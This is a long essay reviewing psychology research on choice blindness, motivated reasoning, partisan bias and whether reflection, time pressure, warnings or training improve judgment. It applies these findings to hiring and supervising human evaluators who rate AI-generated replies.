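A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces, as the original study had. Participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and about a third of their identifications were wrong. So people seem to notice swaps without objecting often when the pictures are memorable, and less often when they are unfamiliar faces. Eight swaps are also easier to notice than the two or three in many other experiments. Wu's participants fall somewhere in between, with 40% showing some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them afterwards but had not objected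 to any at the time.

Someone who notices a swap and plays along has not been fooled, and is only pretending to give reasons. Such cases weaken the claim that people can't tell their own judgments from planted ones. They weaken the results from Lund less, because someone who was only playing along would have little reason to give a changed answer on a new questionnaire a week later. Some people may have noticed the new answer, found that they did not mind it and changed their minds. Several participants in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* said the two pictures were so alike that they could have chosen either.

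### Attitudes that grow stronger through thought alone

Unlike in these experiments, nobody falsified the evaluator's approval. She gave it herself, and the hour only gives her time to think about it. Abraham Tesser studied this simpler situation in the 1970s. In one experiment, people formed an impression of a pleasant or an unpleasant partner. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others worked on a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the pleasant partner more and the unpleasant one less than the distracted group did, although they had learned nothing new.

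Tesser's explanation was that people who already lean one way think of further points that fit the leaning, and reinterpret the ones that don't. Later work supports part of this. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Clarkson, Tormala and Leone in which people given up to 300 seconds to think about something became more confident and more extreme than people given 60. They add that the effect of thinking time varies, and in their own experiment, talking for longer made no difference to people who had accepted the altered answer.

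Giving reasons does not always have this effect. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 65 people to list reasons for their positions on policies such as a flat tax. On the whole, their positions became no more extreme. Only people whose reason merely evaluated the policy, such as by calling it good or bad, took more extreme positions afterward.

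If the effect is real, the supervisor has a reason to distrust rising confidence. An evaluator who leans towards approval may be surer after an hour simply because she has had more time to think, and she would be just as likely to grow surer of a wrong answer as of a right one.

### Giving reasons or explaining how something works

Fernbach and colleagues thought that asking people to explain how a policy would work, instead of why they support it, would have the opposite effect. People tend to believe they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks until they have to explain step by step how these work. They can offer a value or something they have heard as a reason for supporting a policy, but explaining how it would produce its effects requires knowledge that most people lack. The researchers expected people to discover this gap and moderate their views.

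Their first experiment supported this. The 198 participants rated their understanding of six policies and then explained how two of them work. Their ratings fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who had also stated their positions beforehand, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (the strongest possible view). In the second experiment, people who explained how policies work became more moderate, while the 65 who listed reasons did not. The difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance.

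In the third experiment, people received a 20-cent bonus they could donate to a campaign group. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained how the policy works.

The easy remedy these results suggested has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Crawford and Ruscio also found that people held their prior beliefs more strongly after justifying them, which supports the fourth view more clearly than the original experiment did.

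Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong for *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. Those who explained their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions. People may have had arguments ready, because the issues were more controversial than those in the American experiments and the city had recently been through a political conflict.

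The supervisor can still learn from the part that survived. Trying to explain how the body handles the two medicines might show the evaluator how little she knows about it. That alone would not change her rating, but it could lead her to consult a reference book, which participants in these experiments had no particular reason to do.

People who explain a flat tax have to find the steps themselves, but she already has a mechanism from the faulty reply. If she repeats it in her own words, she may feel she understands the medicines better than before. The supervisor should therefore ask about something the reply left out, such as what would happen if the patient's liver were not working properly.

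### Weak opinions and warnings

Whether people accept an altered answer depends a good deal on how sure they were of the original. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people had been 77% certain of the answers they later corrected and 58% certain of the ones they accepted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also found that people were more likely to object to swaps when they had been confident in their choice. But a sceptic would go too far in saying that these experiments only move opinions people hardly held. People had some confidence even in the answers they accepted, and in the first Lund experiment their initial confidence did not predict how far their attitudes later moved.

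Even if the sceptic is right about political opinions, this should not reassure the supervisor much, because evaluators often judge unfamiliar material on which they have no settled view. Wu found that his participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs of replies only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many of these choices were probably close calls, but an AI company would still record them as preferences.

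*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) tested whether a warning works as a safeguard. In the study, 119 students watched films of four minor crimes and tried to pick out each culprit from photographs. Two days later, they had to justify their identifications as if to a judge. For two of the four crimes, the experimenters presented them with an outcome they had not chosen. Some students had just read a warning that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification, others read a warning only after writing their justifications, and a control group got none.

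The warnings did not increase the share of swaps that students had detected by the end, but an early warning may have helped them notice sooner. The published odds imply that students with an early warning objected at once to about 31% of the swaps, compared with 19% in the control group and 14% in each of the two groups that had yet to read their warning. The difference from the control group alone could easily be chance, but the early group did better than all three groups that had not read a warning by then.

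More specific information seemed to increase detection more. At the end of the study, all the students read in a questionnaire that some participants had seen faces they had not chosen, and were asked whether this had happened to them and in which cases. Total detection rose from about 24% to 61%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since half of the outcomes were false. Sagana and colleagues point out that an investigator in a real case would not know whether anything had changed, and so could not give such a precise warning. The supervisor has the same difficulty, because he relies on the evaluator to find out which sentence in the reply is wrong.

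Falling confidence might be a more practical signal. The students' average confidence in an identification fell from 69% to 44% after they saw a false outcome, but only from 71% to 66% after they saw their real one. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident about altered answers, even when they did not notice the alteration. An employer could ask for a confidence rating before and after each review and recheck any judgment whose rating drops sharply.

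This would work best where someone has tampered with a judgment that was sound to begin with. The students remembered the right photograph, or at least a different one, and the false outcome clashed with that memory. The evaluator has no earlier, better opinion of the two medicines. If the reply persuaded her on first reading and she never learned anything that contradicts it, she has no reason to become less confident.

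## Whether better reasoners are more partisan

Motivated System 2 reasoning and the lazy-thinking account differ most over partisans who reason well. Kahan expects politics to sway skilled reasoners more than other people, while Pennycook and Rand expect skill to bring both sides closer to the truth. On the belief-coherence account, skilled reasoners may well end up further apart because their earlier beliefs differ, and party should matter only through those beliefs. The fourth view is about what happens when someone gives reasons, so it makes no prediction about skilled reasoners.

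Most experiments on political material find a partisan gap, but distinguishing between the accounts requires knowing whether the gap widens with ability. This matters in practice to an employer, because hiring evaluators with high CRT or numeracy scores to judge political questions would be a mistake if those people were the most one-sided.

### A disputed record

Researchers have tried many times to replicate Kahan and colleagues' gun-ban result, but disagree on how often they have succeeded. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, listed four earlier attempts and counted them all as successes. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results.

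Some of this disagreement comes from the wording. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they found a partisan gap that was no wider among their more numerate participants. A reader who sees that an experiment "replicated" may therefore have learned only that partisans misread figures, which hardly anyone disputes.

Two of the successful replications are more straightforward. Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people and found the same pattern. Nurse and Grant also found it among 504 Australians who read figures about climate change, and their study is the only independent replication that Stagnaro and colleagues accept as successful.

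The studies with failed or mixed results vary. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a Swedish experiment in which people read figures on refugees and crime. Globally minded people read the figures better when these showed that immigration had reduced crime, and nationally minded people did better when they showed the reverse. Despite this clear partisan gap, Stagnaro and colleagues list the experiment as a failure to replicate the numeracy result. They list a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, but the COVID-19 paper, which shares three authors with that replication, describes it as a failure. Guay and Johnston, whose study is also listed as mixed, mainly tested whether conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals. They found little evidence of this, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who rechecked the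 work.

The COVID-19 experiment is weaker evidence against Kahan than it first appears. In October 2020, days before a presidential election, 1,500 Americans read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, using the numbers from the gun-ban problem. Numeracy did not widen the partisan gap, but there was no gap to widen, and numerate people were no better than others at reading these tables. If a skill does not help people find the answer, we can't tell from the experiment whether they use it selectively.

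Its most striking result came from a table that the researchers had meant to be politically neutral. The table compared how common a dry cough is with COVID-19 and with seasonal flu. 84% of people answered correctly when the numbers showed that it was more common with COVID-19, but 9% did when they showed the opposite. People in both parties apparently answered from what they had heard about the disease. An experimenter who found a difference half that size between Democrats and Republicans might well attribute it to party loyalty.

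Other attempts changed more of the design. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* gave each participant several data problems of varying difficulty, and *Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* tested whether paying people for accuracy made them less partisan about figures on mask mandates. Stagnaro and colleagues count both as failures to replicate. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, a more recent experiment, participants judged two made-up studies, and numerate people treated the two more evenly. The data were too weak to show whether numeracy changed how far people's judgments followed their own attitudes.

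### Who took part

In 2017, Kahan and Peters answered the early failed replications with a paper whose title calls rumours of "nonreplication" greatly exaggerated. They argued that testing their claim requires a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, like the one in the original study, and that small samples of whoever is available may miss the effect.

This makes statistical sense, because seeing whether the gap widens with numeracy requires enough people at each combination of numeracy and politics, including highly numerate conservatives and liberals who struggle with numbers. Mark Brandt, in a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, applied the point to *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, one of the reported failures. It had 66 participants, all students, and only 1% (about one person) were conservative. Brandt noted that having each student solve several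 problems helps a researcher compare problems but not kinds of people. He concluded that the study is little evidence for or against Kahan's result.

The argument works well against the study of 66 students but less well against the larger studies, though most of those also recruited online volunteers. It also made clear what experiment critics would need to run.

Stagnaro and colleagues ran it in January 2022 with 2,355 participants from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel whose organisers recruit members by random sampling across the country instead of waiting for volunteers. Before starting, they asked one of the original authors whether using this panel would answer the objection about samples, and the author agreed it would.

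Each participant was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on it and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then attempted a version of the gun-ban problem that kept the original four numbers but was about a policy on their assigned topic.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). A one-unit increase in numeracy on the researchers' scale raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. Kahan's account predicts a large difference between these two effects, but in the researchers' model the difference was 0.2 points.

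Even among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, whom one would most expect to defend their side, the gap did not grow with numeracy. It shrank with numeracy only on gun control, where concordance made a difference of 19 points among people below the median on numeracy and 2 points among those above it. Taxation came closest to the original result. Both findings could be chance, since each topic had only about 470 participants.

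This is the best single test of the claim, and it went against Kahan. It counts especially against selective effort, the idea that a numerate partisan checks a quick answer only if she dislikes it. The quick answer to this problem is always wrong, so numeracy would help such a person much more when the correct answer was welcome.

The results also weaken the lazy-thinking account. If partisans chose the pleasing answer only because they could not or would not do the arithmetic, the partisan gap should have shrunk as numeracy rose. Across the five topics combined, more numerate people were more accurate, but the gap stayed the same size.

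A partisan gap that stays the same size as numeracy rises may still have different causes at different levels. People who can't solve the problem may guess in their side's favour, while some who can solve it may stop working once they see an answer they like. If the second habit replaced the first at higher levels of numeracy, the gap could stay roughly constant. Stagnaro and colleagues recorded only one answer per person, so their data can't rule this out, but the two habits would have to produce gaps of about the same size, which would be something of a coincidence.

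They also tested the belief-coherence account. People were about 6 points more accurate when the correct answer matched what they already believed about the policy. Adjusting for those beliefs only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs also didn't matter more for more numerate people, whereas Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found that the influence of prior beliefs grew with sophistication. The tasks may explain the difference. People judging how convincing a piece of research is can draw on everything they know about the subject, and those who know more, or think longer, will draw on more. They have much less opportunity to do that when interpreting a table of four numbers.

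### More discerning and more partisan at once

News headlines leave more room for judgment than a table does. Sultan and colleagues pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about headlines. With this much data, they could estimate effects on discernment and response bias together, including effects too small for most single studies to detect.

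People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones (estimated effect 0.66, 95% interval 0.52 to 0.81). Concordance did not reliably affect discernment, but it made people more likely to answer "true" (0.29, interval 0.22 to 0.37). This effect of concordance was larger among people with higher CRT scores (by 0.16, interval 0.09 to 0.24). Sultan and colleagues call this pattern motivated reflection.

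In these results, reflective people are more discerning, as Pennycook and Rand hold, and more partisan in their leanings, as Kahan holds. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, point out that the two findings are compatible, because signal detection theory treats discernment and response bias as separate quantities.

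Sultan and colleagues divided CRT scores and concordance by two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). An effect of 0.66 is therefore the difference in $d'$ between a person one standard deviation above the average CRT score and a person one standard deviation below it, not the effect of one extra correct answer. On this scale, the first person's CRT score is $r = +0.5$ and the second's is $r = -0.5$. Concordance, $k$, is likewise $+0.5$ for a fairly concordant headline and $-0.5$ for a fairly discordant one.

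The average $d'$ was 1.19, so

$$d' = 1.19 + 0.66\,r$$

Let $b$ be the lean towards answering "true". It is the same quantity as $c$ with the sign reversed, so a positive $b$ means a readiness to believe. Two more estimates are needed for it. The average lean was −0.03, and reflective people leaned somewhat more towards "false" overall, with an effect of −0.19:

$$b = -0.03 - 0.19\,r + 0.29\,k + 0.16\,rk$$

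A person then accepts a share $\Phi(b + d'/2)$ of true headlines and $\Phi(b - d'/2)$ of false ones, where $\Phi$ reverses $z$, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For the reflective person and a concordant false headline, $d'$ is 1.52 and $b$ is 0.06, which gives $\Phi(-0.70)$, or 24%. The table shows the other shares. It leaves out two small effects of concordance on discernment that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

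| | Less reflective person | More reflective person |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment, $d'$ | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| Lean towards "true", concordant | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Lean towards "true", discordant | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Partisan gap in the lean | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| True concordant headlines accepted | 73% | 79% |
| True discordant headlines accepted | 65% | 67% |
| False concordant headlines accepted | 40% | 24% |
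| False discordant headlines accepted | 32% | 14% |

By this measure, the reflective person is nearly twice as partisan as the other person. But if half the headlines are true, she also judges about 77% of them correctly, compared with about 67% for the other person. Most importantly, she believes far fewer of the false headlines that favor her side. She would believe more of them if she were using her reasoning ability to talk herself into them.

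The better reasoner is more partisan because she is much less ready than the other person to believe the other side's headlines, while she is only slightly less ready to believe her own side's. Her overall accuracy hides how little her greater discernment helps her with true headlines that are unwelcome. She accepts 67% of them, against the other person's 65%. Her advantage on the other side's news comes almost entirely from rejecting false headlines.

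The example also helps explain why researchers have disagreed. The difference between accepting concordant and discordant headlines grows from about 8 percentage points for the less reflective person to 10 or 12 for the more reflective one. Even an experiment with more than 2,000 participants could easily miss a change of that size if each gave a single answer. Sultan and colleagues accept that small studies would miss so slight an effect, but they are puzzled that larger ones did too. They suspect that researchers have measured ability in different ways and so given the same name to different things, and they advise treating the effect with caution.

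The data also have weaknesses. Eight of the 31 experiments did not measure CRT scores, and the researchers filled these in with the average, so about 31% of the scores are not real measurements. Sixteen of the experiments had no record of which party each headline favoured, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 classify the headlines, after finding that it agreed with existing classifications 88% of the time. They also had to leave out political independents. None of these weaknesses obviously favours one account.

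It is harder to explain why the gap widens than to show that it does. Reflective people may know more about politics, and so recognise more quickly how well a headline fits with other things they have read. That would widen the gap even if they had no wish to protect a party.

### When party counts for more than truth

In the pooled American data, whether a headline was true mattered about four times as much as whether it was concordant (1.19 against 0.29, comparing fairly concordant headlines with fairly discordant ones). Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, found instead that politics influenced belief more than truth did. Their preregistered study used an initial sample of 630 people and a second of 1,100, both matched to the American census. Stanford's account of the research, *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, presents it as overturning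 a 2021 review in which truth mattered more than four times as much as politics.

Stanford reports that the bias extended across party and educational lines, and PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree* adds that it appeared regardless of analytical ability. This is close to what Stagnaro and colleagues found with their tables, and it counts against the hope that ability protects people from partisanship. But the result does not support Kahan's stronger claim that the bias grows with ability, since a bias can appear at every level of ability without growing.

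I don't expect either a headline's truth or its party slant to have the larger effect on people's judgments in general, because the result depends on which headlines the researchers choose.

Truth appears to influence belief more when a study's false headlines are absurd, and party appears to influence it more when the headlines are plausible and have an obvious political slant. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 194,438 people in 40 countries gives some evidence of how much the choice of headlines matters. In most of the experiments, the false headlines came from fact-checking sites. In three papers that instead used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them, people were worse than average at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much instead of too little.

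Pfänder and Altay's results fit the worked example, though they did not compare reflective people with others. Concordance had no reliable effect on discernment but a large effect on scepticism, which they measure as how much further people's ratings of true news are from the ideal than their ratings of false news are. Scepticism was −0.20 for concordant news, which is not reliably different from zero, and 0.58 for discordant news. Partisans doubted the other side's news too much but were not especially gullible about their own side's.

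Perez Santangelo and Solovey found a much larger partisan effect in Argentina. They asked 1,353 supporters of the two main political coalitions to judge 30 statements by politicians, half of them true. A one-standard-deviation increase in concordance raised the lean towards "true" by about 0.66, compared with about 0.15 in the American data. Reflective people were slightly more sceptical overall, but not reliably more discerning (0.016, interval −0.015 to 0.046) or more partisan (0.016, interval −0.006 to 0.037).

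The partisan effect was probably strong partly because every statement appeared with the politician's name and photograph. Participants could judge the speaker instead of the claim, and someone who thinks a politician is a liar has reason to doubt what he says. The researchers also adjusted for numeracy, which overlaps with what the CRT measures, so the adjustment may have hidden some of the CRT's association with better judgment. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that reflective people will be more discerning whatever the material.

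### Reflective voters in Hungary

A Hungarian study supports the same point in a setting closer to manipulation. In *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023) repeated Pennycook and Rand's headline experiment with 991 people, a sample representative of the country's internet users. By April 2021, when the survey took place, Viktor Orbán's government had gained control of most of the country's media, which the researchers describe as a source of systematic disinformation.

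Reflective people were more discerning overall, with a correlation of 0.27. The next table shows how CRT scores correlated with belief in the false headlines alone. A negative correlation means that more reflective people believed them less.

| False headlines | Government voters | Opposition voters |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the voter's own side | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Favouring the other side | −0.01 | −0.27 |
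| Not political | −0.18 | −0.23 |

Faragó and colleagues conclude that more analytic voters on both sides believed false political headlines less. Their table supports this only for opposition voters. Among government voters, analytic thinking made practically no difference to belief in these headlines, although it did help them reject false non-political ones, such as a claim that anyone can learn telepathy.

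Neither of the two main accounts predicts this result. On the lazy-thinking account, reflective government voters should have rejected false headlines whichever side they favoured. If these voters had been defending Orbán, they should have been especially quick to reject false headlines that favoured his opponents, but they were not.

The belief-coherence account explains this better. A person can dismiss telepathy using ordinary knowledge, but to judge a political story she needs reliable beliefs about politics, and years of one-sided coverage may have left government voters with few. Faragó and colleagues also blame the propaganda, but mainly suggest that it made these voters less motivated to use their abilities. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and government voters differ from opposition voters in many other ways. But if the reason is missing or false background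 beliefs, an employer can't count on reflective evaluators to catch errors on a subject they learned mainly from the system they are checking.

### What this means for choosing evaluators and for giving them time

The evidence supports hiring reflective people, at least for material like the headlines in these experiments. They make fewer mistakes and are at most slightly more partisan than other people. They also generally lean towards answering "false", but the American estimates suggest that this is not a drawback even when most of an AI system's answers are correct. For politically neutral items, the estimates imply that the reflective person accepts 74% of true ones and 19% of false ones, while the less reflective person accepts 69% and 36%. If nine in ten items were true, the reflective person would be right about 74% of the time and the less reflective person about 69%.

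A degree is a poor substitute for a reflectiveness test. After Sultan and colleagues accounted for CRT scores and other traits, more educated people were not reliably more discerning, and they leaned slightly towards believing what they read. On political questions, an employer should also recruit from both sides, because numeracy did not reduce the 9-point gap in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, and opposite leanings would partly cancel out in a mixed panel.

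The supervisor can't infer from these experiments what an hour of further thought will do for the evaluator he already has, because they compared different people, who differ in more than how long they think. Sultan and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk were more discerning than participants from Lucid by 0.60, almost as large as the difference between their more and less reflective people. Neither difference shows that a given person's judgment would improve after an hour on Mechanical Turk or an hour of further thought.

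Extra time could make judgments worse even if reflective people remained the better judges. Suppose that after ten minutes a reflective evaluator approves 20% of the false replies she sees, and a less reflective colleague approves 35%. Each then gets an hour, thinks of new reasons why the replies might be right, and approves another 5%, which brings the totals to 25% and 40%. A researcher who compared them only at ten minutes or only at an hour would correctly report that the more reflective person makes fewer errors, but could not tell that the extra time had made both of them worse.

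Reflective people might show a wider partisan gap because they follow politics more closely, even if extra time to think narrows the gap for everyone by letting them check unwelcome claims fairly. Extra time could also widen the gap for everyone. To find out, researchers have to vary how much similar people think and compare their answers.

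## What happens when people are made to think more or less

Several experimenters have randomly assigned people to think more or less about the same material. People who have to hurry should be less partisan if Kahan is right, and less discerning if the lazy-thinking account is right.

When Bago and colleagues let people reconsider hasty judgments of political headlines, discernment improved and the partisan gap stayed the same. Most other experimenters have also limited thinking, since it is easier to impose a deadline than to get people to concentrate for an hour. The supervisor in the medicine case wants more thinking, which seems to help much less than limiting it hurts.

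### Deadlines

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested a deadline without a memory task. Their 760 American participants each judged 32 political headlines and earned five pence for every correct answer. Half had six seconds per headline, a mild restriction given that people in a pilot study took about seven seconds without a limit.

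Time pressure lowered the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 69.6%, and $d'$, which measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17. For unfamiliar headlines, these estimates imply that someone with unlimited time accepts about 63% of true ones and 13% of false ones, while someone in a hurry accepts about 60% and 18%. People's overall bias towards answering "false" hardly changed.

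The partisan gap did not change either. People leaned towards "true" by 0.21 more on fairly concordant headlines than on fairly discordant ones. The deadline changed that difference by 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08, so it did not remove even half of the gap. This null result is firmer than the one from Bago and colleagues, whose margin of error was nearly as large as the gap.

One result slightly favours Kahan. Without a deadline, the partisan gap was wider among people with high CRT scores (by 0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22). With a deadline, this difference almost disappeared, as we would expect if reflective people use their time to defend their side. But the interval for the change runs from −0.24 to 0.05, so the change may be due to chance. Reflective people were also more discerning, and they kept nearly all of that advantage under the deadline, so most of it must come from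 something other than the thinking they do after six seconds.

Extra time strengthened one misleading influence. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it, although they were worse at telling true from false among the headlines they recognised. This effect of recognition was slightly stronger without the deadline (by 0.17, interval 0.05 to 0.29). The researchers suggest that haste interferes with the feeling of ease that makes a familiar claim seem true. Participants said whether they recognised a headline only after judging it, so deciding that it was true may have made some of them feel they had seen it before. If the effect is real, reading more slowly would make an evaluator who has met the same false claim in months of earlier replies more likely to believe it.

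Another weakness of the experiment by Bago and colleagues is that each false headline appeared with the name of a dubious outlet and each true one with the name of a mainstream outlet, so extra time may simply have helped people notice the source. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke left the sources out. They asked some participants for a first reaction within seven seconds and told others to read each headline carefully and take a moment to think.

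Among the 361 people who judged whether headlines were true, careful readers were slightly better at telling true from false. The partisan gap was large in both groups, and careful reading did not reliably change it. This null result is fairly informative because Gawronski and colleagues had planned for a 95% chance of detecting a small effect, but that figure applies to their whole sample of 730, half of whom were deciding whether to share headlines instead.

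Nobody in this experiment judged headlines at an ordinary pace, so the difference could just as easily come from rushing making judgments worse as from care improving them. The two groups also differed less than one would expect from their instructions. The careful group took about four minutes longer over the whole study, or roughly four seconds more for each of the 60 headlines.

A table of figures gives a partisan more to reason about than a headline does. Researchers in Sweden gave 1,211 people three tables that required the same comparison of proportions as the gun-ban problem. In one, crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. In another, companies with gender quotas had done worse than those without. The third was about a skin lotion. Some participants had 45 seconds for each table, and the others had no time limit.

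People who saw themselves as Swedes more than as citizens of the world were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to read the refugee table correctly. People who valued equality in the labour market above free choice were 13 points less likely than the others to read the quota table correctly. Neither division made a difference to accuracy on the skin lotion table. The deadline cut the median time from 56 seconds to 32 and made people less accurate on both political tables. The gaps shrank slightly, as Kahan would predict, but the change was not reliable.

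This null result is weak because dividing 1,211 people by outlook and by deadline leaves only about 300 in each group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points on a change in the gap. The deadline could have removed most of a 14-point gap, or nearly doubled it, and the researchers might not have noticed. Numeracy is a further complication, because in the statistical analysis more numerate people showed a smaller gap over refugees and a larger one over quotas, with or without the deadline.

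Haste reduced accuracy in all of these experiments but did not reliably change partisanship in any of them. Yet when the researchers who ran the headline experiment tested climate arguments, they found that more time strengthened the influence of people's existing beliefs. The difference may be how long people take to see which side a claim supports. Readers can tell at a glance which party a headline flatters, so partisan bias can take full effect within seconds. They need longer to work out which side is supported by an unfamiliar argument about temperatures over 3,000 years, and a deadline can interrupt them before they finish.

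### A distracted mind

A deadline cuts reading short as well as thinking, so some experimenters use a memory task instead.

Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people, nearly all of them students at Chilean universities, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19 with or without holding a five-digit number in mind. Holding the number made no detectable difference. Participants accepted 9.2% of false headlines with it and 8.4% without it, and $d'$ was 2.76 and 2.78, respectively. The researchers did not sort the headlines by participants' attitudes, so the experiment provides no evidence about partisan bias.

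The memory task did occupy people. They recalled fewer digits than in the comparison condition and took 0.7 seconds longer over each headline. But they may have used that extra time to do the thinking the task was meant to prevent. The headlines were also easy. By late 2023, a student had probably heard many times whether masks help against the virus, and could answer from memory. Average discernment was more than twice as high as in the pooled American data on political headlines, which left little room for deliberation to improve it. Puebla and colleagues warn against concluding that mental load has no effect.

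Researchers can also use memory tasks to test whether people need to deliberate to believe what they want. In *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, Kappes and Sharot studied this with personal risks, where no political group has a stake. They asked 49 people to estimate their risk of each of 80 misfortunes, such as a burglary. After each estimate, participants saw how common the event was among people like them, and later they estimated their risk again.

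People moved their estimates by 10.7 points on average when the figure was better than they had expected, and by 7.9 when it was worse. If people have to think of excuses to discount bad news, such as having good locks, they should discount it less when their minds are busy. When participants had to remember a code like "fA72B6" while the figure was on the screen, they learned less from the figures but favoured good news just as much. In another experiment, some figures appeared for half a second instead of four seconds. People again learned less, and discounted bad news about as much as before.

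Kappes and Sharot recruited only about 50 people for each of these two experiments, a number they chose to detect an effect ten times the size of one they elsewhere call small. They calculated that the results were five or six times as likely if the restrictions made no difference to the bias as under the alternative they tested. This is decent evidence against a large role for deliberation, but deliberation could still play a modest one.

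It is also unclear how much deliberation the restrictions prevented. The memory task seems mainly to have stopped people from taking in the figures, because its effect on learning disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how well people remembered them. People can also keep thinking about a number briefly after it leaves the screen.

Still, the results make it doubtful that people discount unwelcome evidence only after building a case against it. An evaluator who hopes she was right about the medicines may give too little weight to a conflicting source as she reads it, before she has thought of any objection. Her supervisor would not solve this problem by giving her either less time or more.

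### More time, more reasons and more money

To learn what people gain by thinking more than usual, researchers need a comparison group that works at its own pace. Isler and Yilmaz had two such groups among their 3,667 British participants, who attempted five reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. The table gives the median time people spent on all five and the average number they got right, calculated from the published results.

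| What participants had to do | Seconds spent | Correct out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special (two groups) | 87 and 93 | 2.2 |
| Answer each problem within 5 seconds | 37 | 1.5 |
| Rely on emotion | 76 | 1.4 |
| Rely on reason | 105 | 2.3 |
| Wait 20 seconds before each answer | 139 | 2.3 |
| Earn 20 pence per correct answer | 105 | 2.5 |
| Explain each answer in writing | 389 | 2.5 |
| Take a short training in common biases | 113 | 2.7 |
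| Take a longer version of the training | 127 | 3.2 |

The compulsory wait is the closest to what the supervisor is offering. It made people spend about 50% longer on the problems than people working at their own pace, but they didn't get more of them right. Isler and Yilmaz also tried a ten-second wait, which was unlikely to help because people working at their own pace already spent about 18 seconds on each problem.

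Telling people to rely on reason did not help either, while telling them to rely on emotion did a lot of harm. When an experiment compares the two instructions, the whole difference may therefore come from the emotional group. People who had read that they should use reason later reported relying on it much more than the comparison groups did, but their answers were no better. The supervisor should therefore not put much weight on an evaluator's report that she thought hard about the reply.

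Conversely, paying people for correct answers improved their scores slightly without changing how much they said they had reasoned. The payments were small, and participants in the other groups also earned 20 pence in total for following instructions, so the experiment may understate the effect of money, and it cannot show what very large sums would do. But however much people are paid, they can only use knowledge and skills that they already have or can get in the time available.

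Writing an explanation raised scores about as much as payment did and took nearly four times as long, although much of that time must have gone on typing. The gain is modest evidence that giving reasons doesn't always entrench a first answer. But these problems suit written explanations, because someone who writes "the ball costs ten cents and the bat costs a dollar more" is close to noticing that the total is too high. Isler and Yilmaz point out that other studies have found explanations useless or even harmful, depending on the task. Writing down a false statement about how the liver clears a medicine does not reveal the error to an evaluator in the same way.

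The training worked best. In the longer version, people answered three trick questions, saw the correct answers with an explanation of each bias, and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. Beside each of the five test problems, they then saw a prompt to pause and reconsider their first answer. They spent less time on the problems than people who had to wait 20 seconds, but got almost one more right. A quarter of them solved all five, compared with about 9% of people left alone. The training gave them a reason to suspect their first answer and some idea of what might be wrong with it. Because the training questions resembled the test problems, the researchers rightly leave open whether the benefit extends to other kinds of judgment.

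### Mistakes that effort cannot reach

Bayrak, Boyacioglu and Yilmaz (2025) tested training of this kind on political news in *Does Reflection Increase Accuracy Rather Than Bias*. Their preregistered experiment had equal numbers of American Democrats and Republicans, and both groups tended to believe and share fake news that suited their side. The training did not make them less likely to accept fake news. It made Democrats, but not Republicans, less willing to share it.

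The training did not reduce belief, which counts against the lazy-thinking account, but Bayrak and colleagues do not report the increase that Kahan would expect for stories that favor people's own side. Perhaps the training did not make people think harder about headlines, since a person can learn to distrust trick questions without becoming suspicious of the news. Or perhaps they did think harder but found nothing wrong, because a headline about a politician contains no calculation they could check.

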